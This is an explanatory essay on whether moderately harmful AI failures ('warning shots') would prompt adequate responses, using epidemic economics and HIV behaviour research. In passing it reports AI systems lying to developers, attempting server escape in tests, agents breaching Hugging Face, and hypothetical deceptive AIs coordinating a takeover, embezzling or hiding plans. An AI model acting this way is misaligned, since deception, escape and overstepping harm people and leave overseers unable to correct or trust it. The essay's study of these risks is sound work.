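# Why moderately harmful AI failures may not provoke an adequate response

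## What the question is and the terms it needs

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger and might lead people to prevent it. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to do little until an AI system causes serious and visible damage, and then to act. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, describes this as a common assumption, usually modeled on the Chernobyl accident and the attacks of September 11, 2001. The post disagrees with the assumption, pointing out that governments grasped the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, another critical post, likens the expectation to the old saying that regulation is written in blood.

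The expectation has some basis in history. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 led to binding international treaties within months. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had said in private that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (Gardels, 2026) recounts a podcast interview in which Russell described the executive's other scenario, where governments stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows. Russell's account is second-hand, and the executive is unnamed.

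A limited AI disaster could do enough damage to fill the news for a month and still leave most people, firms and governments with good reasons of their own to carry on as before. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis that favours halting the development of more capable AI, concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI and human extinction, describes the reaction to the warning signs up to August 2025 as a "collective shrug". Those signs included AI systems that lied to their developers and, in laboratory tests, tried to escape the servers they ran on.

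Almost nobody acts on a trivial harm, and a sufficiently terrible one frightens nearly everyone, but moderate harms have made people complacent in some cases and cautious in others. The question is when each response occurs. There is a much longer record of how people respond to epidemics and engineering accidents than to AI failures.

### Severity, prevalence and precaution

Bicycle theft can illustrate most of the terms. *Severity* is how bad one instance of a harm is for the person or organization that suffers it. For a stolen bicycle, this is the price of the bicycle and the nuisance of replacing it. *Prevalence* is how common the harm is at a given time, and so how likely a person is to experience it. In this example, it is the share of bicycles in the neighbourhood that thieves are currently stealing.

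Severity and prevalence vary independently. Colds are common and mild, while lightning injuries are rare and grave. A careful bicycle owner would multiply the two to find the expected loss from theft. If thieves take one bicycle in fifty each year, the owner of a $1,000 bicycle has an expected loss of $20 a year. The owner of a $200 bicycle has the same expected loss where thieves take one in ten. People may respond differently to these two risks, which is one reason to keep the terms separate.

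A *voluntary precaution* is a step that people or firms take to protect themselves, at some expense or inconvenience, without being ordered to. The cyclist buys a heavier lock. A company keeps a new AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) away from its customer records, even though this is less convenient. A *collective response* consists of laws, standards, agreements or spending that bind or protect everyone. The city might pay for guarded parking or require second-hand dealers to check serial numbers.

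An *externality* is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the one who makes it. A heavier bicycle lock may send the thief to the next bicycle, which harms a neighbour. An owner who spends an afternoon helping the police catch the thief protects the whole street but gets only a small part of the benefit. People who weigh the full burden of a precaution against their own share of its benefit will tend to do too little. This is much of the case for collective responses. One remedy is to make the decider pay for the harm. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley said of AI developers at a hearing in September 2026, "if you break it, you pay for it".

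As an example of a warning shot, suppose a cyclist finds deep scratches on their bicycle lock where someone tried to cut it and gave up. The cyclist has lost nothing and now has evidence that the bicycle could be stolen. The scratches might prompt them to buy a better lock, but they might also persuade them that the present lock works.

The military metaphor is slightly misleading. A guard who fires a warning shot means to communicate a threat, and the person it is aimed at usually understands. Most of the events that people call AI warning shots are like the thief's scratches, which weren't meant to communicate anything. Observers have to work out for themselves whether such an event is a warning.

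### Beliefs, private behaviour and policy

An event can change what people believe, what they do to protect themselves, and what governments do. It can also change one of these without changing the others.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Warning shots*, gives an everyday example of changed behaviour. Its writer had known for some time that a habit was unhealthy, but was young and felt fine. Then a routine blood test at work showed a high level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and the writer changed habits almost immediately. The writer says that none of the known facts had changed, but the test gave new information about the writer's own health, so the example is better evidence that personal information can change the behaviour of someone who hasn't acted on general knowledge.

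It is easy to find cases in which alarm did not lead to policy. COVID-19 drew the world's attention to pandemics, and experts could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started it. Yet If Anyone Builds It notes that the riskiest gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious, continued largely unhindered around the world in August 2025, although the United States was inclined to stop funding it with public money. AI has produced at least one similar case. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that senators demanded information after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Liu found them split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

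An event can also change policy without changing the relevant beliefs. Some members of the US government already wanted to topple the government of Iraq before the attacks of September 2001. The attacks made that plan politically possible, though Iraq had little to do with them.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for an event to lead to policy. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough to matter. It must be vivid, sudden and surprising, since an observer who fully expected it has no reason to reconsider. People must then blame AI for it and turn against further AI development instead of calling for more AI as a defence. Finally, someone must have a workable policy ready.

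An incident's vividness depends only loosely on the damage it does. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but it made little impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the south-eastern United States, caused no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's control systems. But the operator stopped the flow of fuel in response, which led to queues, panic buying and the direct involvement of the White House. The panic buying was a voluntary precaution with a harmful externality, since each driver who filled up early left less for the rest.

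None of the eight conditions concerns what people do to protect themselves. This is typical of the AI debate, which is mostly about governments. Much of the evidence from disease, however, concerns private choices, such as whether to vaccinate a child or stay at home. A finding that people become more careful as deaths rise is evidence about private precautions, like the cyclist's lock, but isn't enough by itself to predict what a legislature will do.

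### Why people dispute the term "warning shot"

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular, because an event counts as one only if it convinces people of the danger. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* uses the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users. Some people saw a system out of its makers' control, others saw a minor bug that engineers could easily patch, and many found it funny. Branwen concludes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who promise to take a danger seriously after a warning shot therefore haven't said what kind of event would convince them.

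Branwen adds a reason to expect the unconvinced to stay that way. Early failures come from weak systems, so they will look amateurish and perhaps even adorable. A small child who coldly threatens to kill you is comical because children almost always grow up into normal adults, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI. A *near miss*, an event that could have been a disaster but did little damage, can also seem either alarming or reassuring. During the Cold War, commanders came close to ordering nuclear attacks several times. One can take those episodes as proof of terrible danger, or feel reassured because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945.

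Some common definitions of "warning shot" are open to the charge of circularity. The introductory explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* defines the term as a dangerous event that "sparks concern" about advanced AI. On that wording, an event that alarms nobody is not a warning shot, so the claim that warning shots cause alarm is true by definition.

Leaving the response out of the definition partly solves this problem. One can first describe what happened, how much harm it did and what larger harm the same fault could cause, and only then ask whether anyone reacted. The definition at the outset therefore requires only that the event *might* lead people to act. But people can still disagree about whether an event shows a larger danger at all. Scratches on a lock are informative only to someone who knows that thieves come back with better tools. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* similarly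 argues that people need a prior picture of the world in which the event means something.

A second dispute concerns how bad an event has to be. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that the first advanced AI systems would probably be very similar to one another. If they were deceptive, they could all wait and act together at the best moment, so a warning of the deception was unlikely. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected warnings by default. Humans constantly deceive one another in small ways and get caught, which teaches everyone that deception happens. Shah saw no reason for AI to differ unless its abilities jumped suddenly.

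Much of this disagreement was about what "warning shot" meant. Hubinger meant a system already in use that causes obvious real-world harm. Shah also counted laboratory findings if they could create consensus among experts. One of his examples was an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling for points and never finishing the race. A third participant required deaths or the loss of millions of dollars. This participant expected plenty of evidence in any case, and thought of a warning shot as something that alarms people who don't respond to evidence.

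The same participant separated strong warnings from weak ones. In a strong warning, an AI system tries to take over the world and fails, and caution rises a great deal. Weak warnings are everything less than that, and the participant expected them to raise caution only moderately. Shah thought weak warnings could raise it a lot, assuming people were not already being very careful. Asked for numbers, Shah gave the following estimates, which assume that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of each level of harm are doing a significant amount of work.

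| Level of event | Example | Shah's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor, with little effect on caution | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it appears to grasp it | Had already happened |
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to trust | An assistant falsely claims not to know how to use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
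| Major, with great damage | An AI blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Strong | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These were quick guesses, and Shah called the last one little more than a refusal to rule anything out. But both sides accepted that a successful takeover might come without a failed one before it. The third participant compared the situation to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning even though their discontent has grown gradually. If that is right, people will have to learn from the events in the middle rows of the table, which do real harm but are far from the worst that could happen.

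### What an adequate response would be

A response is *adequate* if it is in proportion to the expected harm, including harm that nobody has seen yet. Expected harm is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose a fault in an AI system causes an incident that costs $1 million to clean up and, if left alone, has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The unseen part of the expected harm is then $10 million a year. A firm that spends in proportion to the $1 million incident will spend far too little, though it will probably believe its response was thorough.

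The standard also has an upper limit, because precautions cost money and mean giving up some benefits. A large response isn't necessarily an adequate one. The invasion of Iraq, for example, was an enormous response but hardly a proportionate way to reduce the danger that the September 11 attacks had revealed.

Experts can estimate the expected damage from many familiar harms well enough to say whether people are doing too little, but they disagree enormously about the damage to expect from advanced AI. In Gardels's account, Russell says that some company heads put the chance of human extinction at 10, 20, 25 or even 50 per cent if they succeed in building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the 2020 discussion, Shah reported that many experts at the time believed the existing approach to AI would never reach that level.

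The gap matters because the unseen harm makes up most of the total. In a world of eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. Two people who held these estimates could agree on every detail of an AI incident and the measures that followed, yet differ by a factor of ten thousand on how much prevention it called for. They should find it easier to agree on a minimum. On either estimate, the measures are inadequate if they do not cover the harm that has already occurred, or if they leave the fault behind it in place when a fix would be cheap.

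## A simple model of when people take precautions

Economic epidemiology is the study of how infections spread among people who change their behaviour to avoid them. In older epidemic models, people's behaviour stayed fixed, so a severe disease would spread as far as a mild one that was equally contagious. *Rational Epidemics and Their Public Control* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1996) compares that approach with an economic one, in which people weigh the risk of infection against the burden of avoiding it.

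HIV prompted much of this work in the 1990s, and COVID-19 revived it. McAdams (2020), in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, notes that the economists of the 1990s had apparently missed a 1986 paper in which the epidemiologists Fine and Clarkson analysed the same kind of choice. The approach suits the question of moderate harms because it treats severity and prevalence as separate variables, and because prevalence depends on what people do.

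### The precaution rule

Suppose an uninfected person can avoid an infection completely by taking a precaution, such as staying at home, that costs *c* a week. Let β be the weekly rate at which an unprotected person would catch the infection if everyone else had it. If only a share *I* of the population has it, the rate is β*I*. Let *L* be the severity of one infection, in the same units as *c*. A week without precautions then brings an expected loss of β*IL*, and the person takes the precaution when

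β*IL* > *c*.

If we divide both sides by β*L*, we find that the person takes precautions once prevalence is above *c*/(β*L*). This threshold is lower for a more severe infection.

This version of the rule compares only the burden of taking the precaution for one week with that week's risk. Philipson (1999), in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, describes the version he and Geoffard used, in which people also consider their future. It has the same form, with a threshold prevalence that is higher if the precaution is burdensome or people care little about the future, and lower if the infection is severe or spreads easily.

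*L* covers only the harm people consider when they decide, which McAdams calls the "perceived harm". Someone already infected gains nothing from the precaution, so under this rule they don't take it, even though it would protect others.

Prevalence elasticity is the percentage change in precaution when prevalence rises by 1 per cent. For one person following the rule, it is zero except at the threshold, because the person does nothing below the threshold and takes the full precaution above it. The measure is more useful for a population whose members have different thresholds, because the population responds gradually. Philipson shows that if the response is strong enough, an uninfected person's risk of catching a disease can fall as the disease becomes more common. This happens roughly when a 1 per cent rise in prevalence leads people to cut their exposure by more than 1 per cent.

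### Where prevalence settles

The simplest case is an infection that people can catch again as soon as they recover. Let γ be the weekly rate of recovery. If nobody takes precautions, a fraction β*I*(1 − *I*) of the population catches the infection each week and a fraction γ*I* recovers. These fractions are equal when *I* = 1 − γ/β, which is the unchecked prevalence.

If the unchecked prevalence is below *c*/(β*L*), nobody has a reason to take precautions, and the infection spreads as far as it can. If it is above, prevalence rises to *c*/(β*L*) and stays there, because every uninfected person would take precautions if it went higher and they would all stop if it went lower. The unchecked prevalence equals *c*/(β*L*) when the severity *L* is *c*/(β − γ). People put up with an infection less severe than this, and some of them take precautions against a more severe one.

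McAdams calls the resulting stalemate "epidemic limbo". The disease is bad enough that some people avoid it but not so bad that everyone does. If infection gives lasting immunity, the limbo ends once enough people have had the disease, but if people can catch it repeatedly, the limbo can go on indefinitely.

McAdams cites two results that show how much the harm from an epidemic depends on people's reasons to stay careful. Del Valle and colleagues (2005) simulated a smallpox attack on a city of one million. With no change in behaviour, over 966,000 people caught the disease. When people quickly adopted and kept up habits that cut transmission by 90 per cent, only 306 did. Reluga (2010) modelled people who chose each week how much to keep their distance. Across a fairly wide range of assumptions, voluntary distancing reduced the total harm of an epidemic by at most 30 per cent, because people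 had less reason to stay at home as cases fell.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, β is 0.2 a week, the recovery rate is 0.1 a week, and the cost of the precaution is 1 a week. An infection then lasts ten weeks on average. Unchecked prevalence is 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50 per cent, and the threshold severity is 1/(0.2 − 0.1), or 10.

If an infection has a severity of 5, nobody takes precautions and half the population is infected. At 10, people are indifferent between taking precautions and not, and prevalence is still 50 per cent. At 20, prevalence settles at 1/(0.2 × 20), or 25 per cent, and at 100 it settles at 5 per cent.

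The illness lasts ten weeks, and an infected person suffers a tenth of its severity each week, so the weekly harm per member of the population is 0.1 × *I* × *L*. This is 0.25 at severity 5 and 0.5 at each of the other three severities. Above the threshold, doubling the severity halves prevalence, so the harm people can see stays the same.

Next, suppose that each infection also does 30 units of hidden harm, meaning harm that people ignore when they decide on precautions. It might fall on others, such as patients who lose a hospital bed. It might also be a small chance of catastrophe, such as a one-in-a-million chance that an infection produces a new strain that does 30 million units of harm. Total hidden harm rises with the number of infections, regardless of how much people fear each one, so it is largest when prevalence is highest.

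Philipson criticizes measures of public health that count only the harm of illness and leave out the cost of precautions. His example is polio, which caused no infections in the United States when he wrote, and so no measured harm, although parents and doctors still spent time and money vaccinating every child. In the worked example, new infections match recoveries only when half the population is uninfected and unprotected. At severity 20, a quarter of the population is infected and the remaining quarter takes precautions, at an average cost of 0.25 per head. At severity 100, 45 per cent take precautions and the average cost rises to 0.45.

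| Severity | Prevalence | Visible infection harm | Hidden harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.1 |

Total damage is highest at severity 10, where the infection is as severe as it can be without leading anyone to take precautions. An infection ten times as severe does little more than half as much damage.

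A treatment can therefore increase total harm. Suppose doctors find a drug that reduces the severity of an infection from 20 to 10. People stop taking precautions, prevalence doubles, and visible harm stays the same. Hidden harm doubles too, so total harm rises from 1.5 to 2.0. This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. McAdams describes the same possibility for treatments and imperfect vaccines.

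The peak depends on the size of the hidden harm. Above the threshold, having one fewer person infected means having one more person taking precautions. This change costs 1 a week and prevents 0.1 infections a week, so it reduces total harm only if the hidden harm of an infection is more than 10. With no hidden harm, the totals at the four severities are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, so a more severe infection is always worse. With a hidden harm of exactly 10, the total is 1.0 at every severity from the threshold upwards.

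Visible harm alone can also peak at a middle severity if people are more sensitive to severity than they are under the precaution rule. Philipson points out that a standard measure of the cost of illness may rise and then fall as a disease gets worse, making the more harmful disease look like an improvement. For example, if people feared an infection of severity 100 as though it were 200, prevalence would be 2.5 per cent and visible harm only 0.25.

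### A government that waits for visible harm

Suppose a government acts only when visible infection harm exceeds 0.6 per person per week. Without private precautions, it would act on any infection with a severity above 12, and at severity 100 visible harm would reach 5. But private precautions keep visible harm at or below 0.5, so the government never acts. At severity 10, it sees a quarter of the total harm.

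This result depends on the precaution's low cost, which leads people to protect themselves and keeps the problem small enough for the government to ignore. Visible harm can't exceed half the precaution's weekly cost, so if that cost were above 1.2, some infections would do more than 0.6 in visible harm.

Whether the government acts also depends on how it measures harm. Visible harm here is the suffering of everyone who is ill in a given week. If the government instead multiplied each week's new infections by their severity, it would see a temporary surge before people became careful, reaching 0.75 at severity 20 and 0.95 at severity 100, which would be enough to make it act. But at severity 10 this figure never passes 0.5 either, so the infection with the largest total harm goes unnoticed on both measures.

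Philipson is less worried about government inaction. He argues that the case for subsidizing precautions weakens as cases of a disease rise, because many people are already protecting themselves and the subsidy pays them for what they would have done anyway. This is a fair point about late subsidies, but it is weaker when much of the harm is hidden, because people take precautions only in response to the harm they can see.

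Waiting can also make the best response no longer worthwhile. McAdams describes a model by Bethune and Korinek (2020) in which a planner who knows who is infected decides how much to restrict each person. For a severe disease, the planner always restricts people enough to make prevalence fall. For a mild disease, the planner eliminates it if it is rare, but above a prevalence of about 15 per cent it is better to limit the disease than to eliminate it. A government that waited until a mild disease was common would therefore be right not to eliminate it, even though doing so earlier would have been worthwhile.

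### Which assumptions produce the peak

The example assumes that people know the current prevalence, face identical costs, can protect themselves completely, and ignore a hidden harm that is the same for every infection. The table below shows the total harm when only one of these assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Severity 5 | Severity 10 | Severity 20 | Severity 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
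| Original example | 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| People learn the prevalence four weeks late | 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Cost of precaution varies evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Cost of precaution varies evenly from 0 to 2 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Precaution blocks only 40% of infections | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Hidden harm is three times the severity | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.45 |

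If people react to the prevalence of four weeks ago, they start taking precautions too late and give them up too late, so the infection comes in waves. At severity 100, prevalence swings between about 3 and 7 per cent. The average over a whole cycle barely changes, and the peak stays where it was. But the waves could prompt the government to act on the severe infection. At severity 100, visible harm reaches 0.71 at the top of a wave, which is above the government's trigger of 0.6. The milder infections stay below the trigger, with visible harm reaching just under 0.60 at severity 20.

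Philipson likewise finds that cycles in vaccination require a delay between prevalence and demand, but Ye, Zino and colleagues (2020), in *Game-theoretic modeling of collective decision-making during epidemics*, produced waves without a built-in delay. They simulated 20,000 people facing an infection modelled on gonorrhoea. Each person weighed the risk, the cost of protection and what their acquaintances were doing. A population alarmed by even a small outbreak eliminated the disease. A population whose alarm grew in proportion to prevalence had repeated waves, and one that took little notice until the disease was common ended up with it permanently. Conformity may have acted as a delay in the population that had waves, since people who copy their neighbours are slow to start a precaution and slow to drop it.

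Conformity can also make a population respond earlier than the individual calculation would suggest. In the cautious population, people widely adopted protection at a prevalence of around 6 per cent, although the risk alone didn't justify it for everyone until about 18 per cent. McAdams describes a related effect when people go out mainly to meet others. Once some stay at home, the rest have less reason to go out, and the whole population can withdraw at once. A moderate harm that set off such a response wouldn't persist for lack of precautions.

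People differ in how easily they can take precautions. Some can work from home, for example, and others can't. *Economics and Epidemics* (2026), a model of this type, represents these differences by giving people needs of varying urgency, so uninfected people still make their most important trips when the risk is high. In the worked example, if the burden of precaution varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the people with the lowest burden start protecting themselves at severity 5 instead of 10. The peak moves down to severity 5 and shrinks to 1.75.

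If costs vary from 0 to 2, the peak in the middle disappears. Some people then find it worthwhile to avoid even a very mild infection, and total harm falls steadily as severity rises. The greatest damage comes from an infection so mild that people hardly notice it, where the total is close to 1.5. The original peak therefore depends on there being a range of severities over which nobody bothers to take precautions. (In this version, a 1 per cent rise in prevalence raises the number of people taking precautions by exactly 1 per cent, a prevalence elasticity of 1.)

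Suppose the precaution prevents only 40 per cent of infections. It is then less worthwhile, so nobody takes it until severity reaches 25. By severity 75, every uninfected person takes it, but prevalence remains at 17 per cent because the precaution doesn't work well enough. Beyond that point, more severe infections do more damage. The total peaks at 2.75 at severity 25 and falls to 2.58 at severity 75, but then rises again, passing its earlier peak at a severity of about 85 and continuing upward. The government now acts, because visible harm passes 0.6 at severity 12, well before anyone takes the precaution. In this example, the peak remains the worst case only if the precaution blocks at least half of infections.

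The most important change to the model is to let hidden harm grow with severity, because hidden and visible harm often have the same source. A disease that kills more of its victims probably also orphans more children. If hidden harm is always three times the visible severity, each infection still does 30 units of hidden harm at severity 10, but it does 300 at severity 100. The fall in prevalence exactly offsets this increase, so total harm never falls as severity rises, and the peak disappears. If hidden harm grows more slowly than severity, there can still be a peak. For example, there is one if hidden harm is 30 at the threshold and doubles each time severity quadruples.

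So whether moderate harms do the most total damage depends largely on whether the hidden part of a harm grows in proportion to the visible part, which we can't determine from the model.

People may also care about some of the hidden harm. McAdams considers infected people who know they are infected and place some value on not infecting someone else. In the worked example, they would isolate themselves from the start of an outbreak if that value were more than 5, and the disease would die out after a few cases. A modest concern for others would therefore eliminate the problem, but only if people know they are infected. McAdams also shows that symptomless infection weakens even self-interested caution, because people who may already have had the disease without noticing have less to gain from avoiding it.

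People's precautions also depend on what they expect to happen later. People who expect a perfect vaccine next month have a strong reason to avoid infection until then, while people who expect a perfect cure have little reason to, because anyone who falls ill now will soon recover.

The precaution rule also assumes that people become more cautious as danger grows, but some may become fatalistic and give up precautions because infection seems likely whatever they do. The rule covers only precautions that people renew each week, so it needs changing for vaccination, where one decision can protect someone for years.

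### The region-beta paradox

Psychologists have described a similar pattern in how people recover from bad experiences. Suppose someone walks to places up to a mile away and cycles to anywhere farther. At 3 miles an hour on foot and 12 by bicycle, they take 20 minutes to reach a place one mile away but only 10 to reach a place two miles away. Any place between one and four miles away takes them less time to reach than a place exactly one mile away. This range of distances is called "region beta", which is unrelated to the contact rate β.

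Injuries can work the same way. Someone with a shattered kneecap goes to a surgeon, while someone with a slightly bad knee may live with the ache for years because it never seems worth an operation. This is close to the precaution rule, since the remedy is burdensome and only the worse problem justifies it.

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2004), in *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad*, tested a version of this model in which the remedy is mental. They proposed that intense distress triggers psychological processes that reduce it, such as finding an excuse for the person who caused it, but that mild distress may not. People are unaware of these processes, so they expect intense distress to last longer than mild distress. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Happiness* gives the example of someone who gets over a spouse's infidelity but is still annoyed about the dirty dishes.

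The experiments were about how long people dislike someone who has done wrong. In the first, participants predicted that the more they disliked the wrongdoer at the start, the longer the dislike would last. In the second, they expected their dislike to last longer if the wrongdoer had hurt them a lot than if the wrongdoer had hurt them a little, but the opposite happened. In the third, they expected it to last longer if the wrongdoer had hurt them a lot than if the wrongdoer had hurt someone else a lot, and again the opposite happened.

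Wilson and Gilbert's *Explaining Away: A Model of Affective Adaptation* (2008) argues that people's feelings about an event fade as they explain it to themselves. Research on health offers some indirect support. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of how people mispredict their feelings, cites a study of patients whose bowel had been surgically diverted through an opening in the abdomen. Those whose operation was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose operation was permanent. The review attributes this to people adapting better when they could do nothing about their condition. It also cites evidence that people with chronic pain are less satisfied with life than people with severe physical impairments. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment because the groups may differ in other ways.

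Psychologists have argued about the wider claim that people overestimate their future feelings. Levine, Lench and colleagues re-examined the evidence for it in *Accuracy and artifact* (2012), and Wilson and Gilbert defended it in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). The region-beta result concerns only the order in which two feelings fade, so it could hold even if people predict the strength of their feelings fairly well.

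A bigger limitation for the question of moderate harms is that the experiments measured dislike rather than precautions. In the epidemic model, a severe infection does less total damage because people act to avoid it, which makes it rarer. The people in these experiments came to feel better about someone who had hurt them badly, but that person was no less likely to do it again. If anger drives people to demand protection, they could stop demanding it sooner after a severe harm than after a mild one. The epidemic model predicts the reverse for private caution, with people doing more to avoid the severe harm.

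## HIV: how people responded to a severe and hidden infection

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, spread for years before anyone knew it existed. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but *HIV and sexual behavior change* (Oster, 2012) cites a study of blood taken in rural Zaire in the mid-1970s that found the virus in almost 1 per cent of the people tested. Until effective drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, infection was nearly always fatal, but people usually lived for about ten years after being infected and felt well for most of that time.

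The delay between infection and illness hid most of the epidemic. Suppose the delay is ten years and the number of people ever infected doubles every two years. Only people infected at least ten years ago have fallen ill, and the total back then was a thirty-second of today's. For every visible case, 31 people carry the virus and feel well. Even if all transmission stopped tomorrow, the number of new cases of illness each year would keep rising for ten years.

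Under the precaution rule, an infection this severe should make people careful at a very low prevalence, but only if they know the prevalence. Someone who meant to start using condoms once 0.1 per cent of people were infected, but who estimated this from the number who were ill, would start when 3.2 per cent were infected.

### Condoms and AIDS in the United States

*The responsiveness of the demand for condoms to the local prevalence of AIDS* (Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson, 1996) compared young Americans' condom use with the prevalence of AIDS in their states. The data came from a national survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly, and the sample was the 8,924 respondents who were aged 25 to 27 at some point between 1984 and 1990. Because the study used the prevalence of AIDS and not of HIV infection, it measured the response to the visible part of the epidemic.

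According to Philipson's later review, in 1984, when AIDS was still rare, people in the worst-affected states were no more likely to use condoms than people elsewhere. In both 1988 and 1990, condom use rose steadily from the least affected quarter of the sample to the most affected. The increase was greatest among sexually active single men and single men in cities. Married people, who had much less to fear from a local rise in AIDS, did not respond to it. Local AIDS prevalence accounted for more than half of the growth in condom use among young adults in the second half of the 1980s.

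The size of the response is harder to determine. According to Ahituv and colleagues, a "1 percent increase" in AIDS prevalence raised condom use by up to 50 per cent in the most responsive groups. If that meant a proportional increase, the prevalence elasticity would be 50, and a 10 per cent rise in AIDS cases would multiply condom use in those groups by six. The phrase more plausibly means a rise of one percentage point, which would have been an enormous increase in AIDS for any state at the time.

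States with more AIDS cases may have differed in other ways that explain part of the pattern. For example, they probably had more news coverage and more public campaigns. The comparison with married people makes a general change in attitudes to condoms a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out the effect of a campaign aimed at single people. In 1984 and 1986, condom use was lower in states where AIDS was more common, after the researchers allowed for other differences. Low condom use may have helped AIDS to spread in those states, so causation may run in both directions.

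Auld (2006), in *Estimating Behavioral Response to the AIDS Epidemic*, followed gay men in San Francisco, who faced a far greater danger than the average young American. When local HIV prevalence rose by 10 per cent, the average man reduced risky behaviour by about 5 per cent. His risk of infection would still have risen by about 4.5 per cent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), so this caution slowed the epidemic without reversing it. Men at high risk, who had the most opportunities to pass the virus on, responded less than men at low risk.

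AIDS had relatively few cases partly because so many people had changed their sex lives. Philipson uses this caution to defend spending on AIDS research, which many economists thought was too high for a disease with so few cases. He counts what people give up to avoid a disease as part of its burden.

### Why the response in Africa looked weaker

By the early 2000s, between 5 and 10 per cent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had HIV, but most research had found little change in sexual behaviour there. Oster tried to explain this using household surveys from 14 countries between 2001 and 2007. HIV prevalence in the surveys ranged from under 1 per cent in Senegal to 24 per cent in Lesotho.

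In the raw data, people in places with more HIV had slightly more risky sex. This doesn't show that they were indifferent to the danger, because risky sex spreads HIV. To isolate HIV's effect on behaviour, Oster used each place's distance from the centre of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, near the earliest known human cases. The virus reached nearby places sooner and had longer to spread there, while distance itself should not affect sexual behaviour. As a check, Oster found that among people old enough to have started having sex before the epidemic, premarital sex in their youth was unrelated to distance.

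Oster used only the differences in prevalence that distance could explain, and found that a doubling of HIV prevalence reduced the share of married people with more than one partner by 20 per cent. The share who had several partners and did not use condoms fell by about 30 per cent. The estimates for unmarried people were smaller and less consistent. This response was modest for a fatal disease. If exposure fell by 20 per cent when prevalence doubled, the risk of infection would still rise by 60 per cent.

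Oster's explanation is that people who expect to die young anyway lose fewer years of life to HIV. If HIV kills about ten years after infection, a man who would otherwise live eleven more years loses one year, while a man who would otherwise live fifty more loses forty. In the precaution rule, severity is therefore much lower for the first man, so he has much less reason to be careful.

Oster used two causes of early death to test this. Where the climate ruled out malaria, a doubling of HIV cut risky sex among married people by around 60 per cent. Where malaria was a threat for seven or more months of the year, risky sex seemed to increase. The size of this contrast is a reason for doubt, because malaria caused only about 3 per cent of adult deaths not due to HIV. The theory also predicts a weaker response in malarial areas, not a reversed one. Malarial places may well differ in other ways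 that affect how people respond.

The evidence from childbirth is more convincing. Childbirth caused about 30 per cent of deaths not due to HIV among women of childbearing age, and younger women still had most of that risk ahead of them. In regions where childbirth killed many women, women in their early twenties responded less to HIV than women over 30. Oster compared this gap with the gap between younger and older men, which helps rule out explanations that apply to young people of both sexes.

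Oster found no sign that people responded more in areas where they knew more about preventing HIV. An experiment in Kenya suggests that the response depends on what people know. For *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?*, Dupas (2011) told teenagers how the risk of HIV infection varied with a partner's age. Older men were more likely to have the virus, which a girl could not have discovered by looking at them. The sample was 328 primary schools, according to *HIV/AIDS Prevention Through Relative Risk Information for Teenage Girls in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials.

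Teenage pregnancy fell by 28 per cent. Childbearing with men at least five years older fell by 61 per cent, according to J-PAL, and childbearing with adolescent partners did not rise. The official curriculum, which taught only abstinence, had no effect on pregnancy. Dupas concludes that teenagers changed whom they slept with and whether they used protection more readily than whether they had sex at all.

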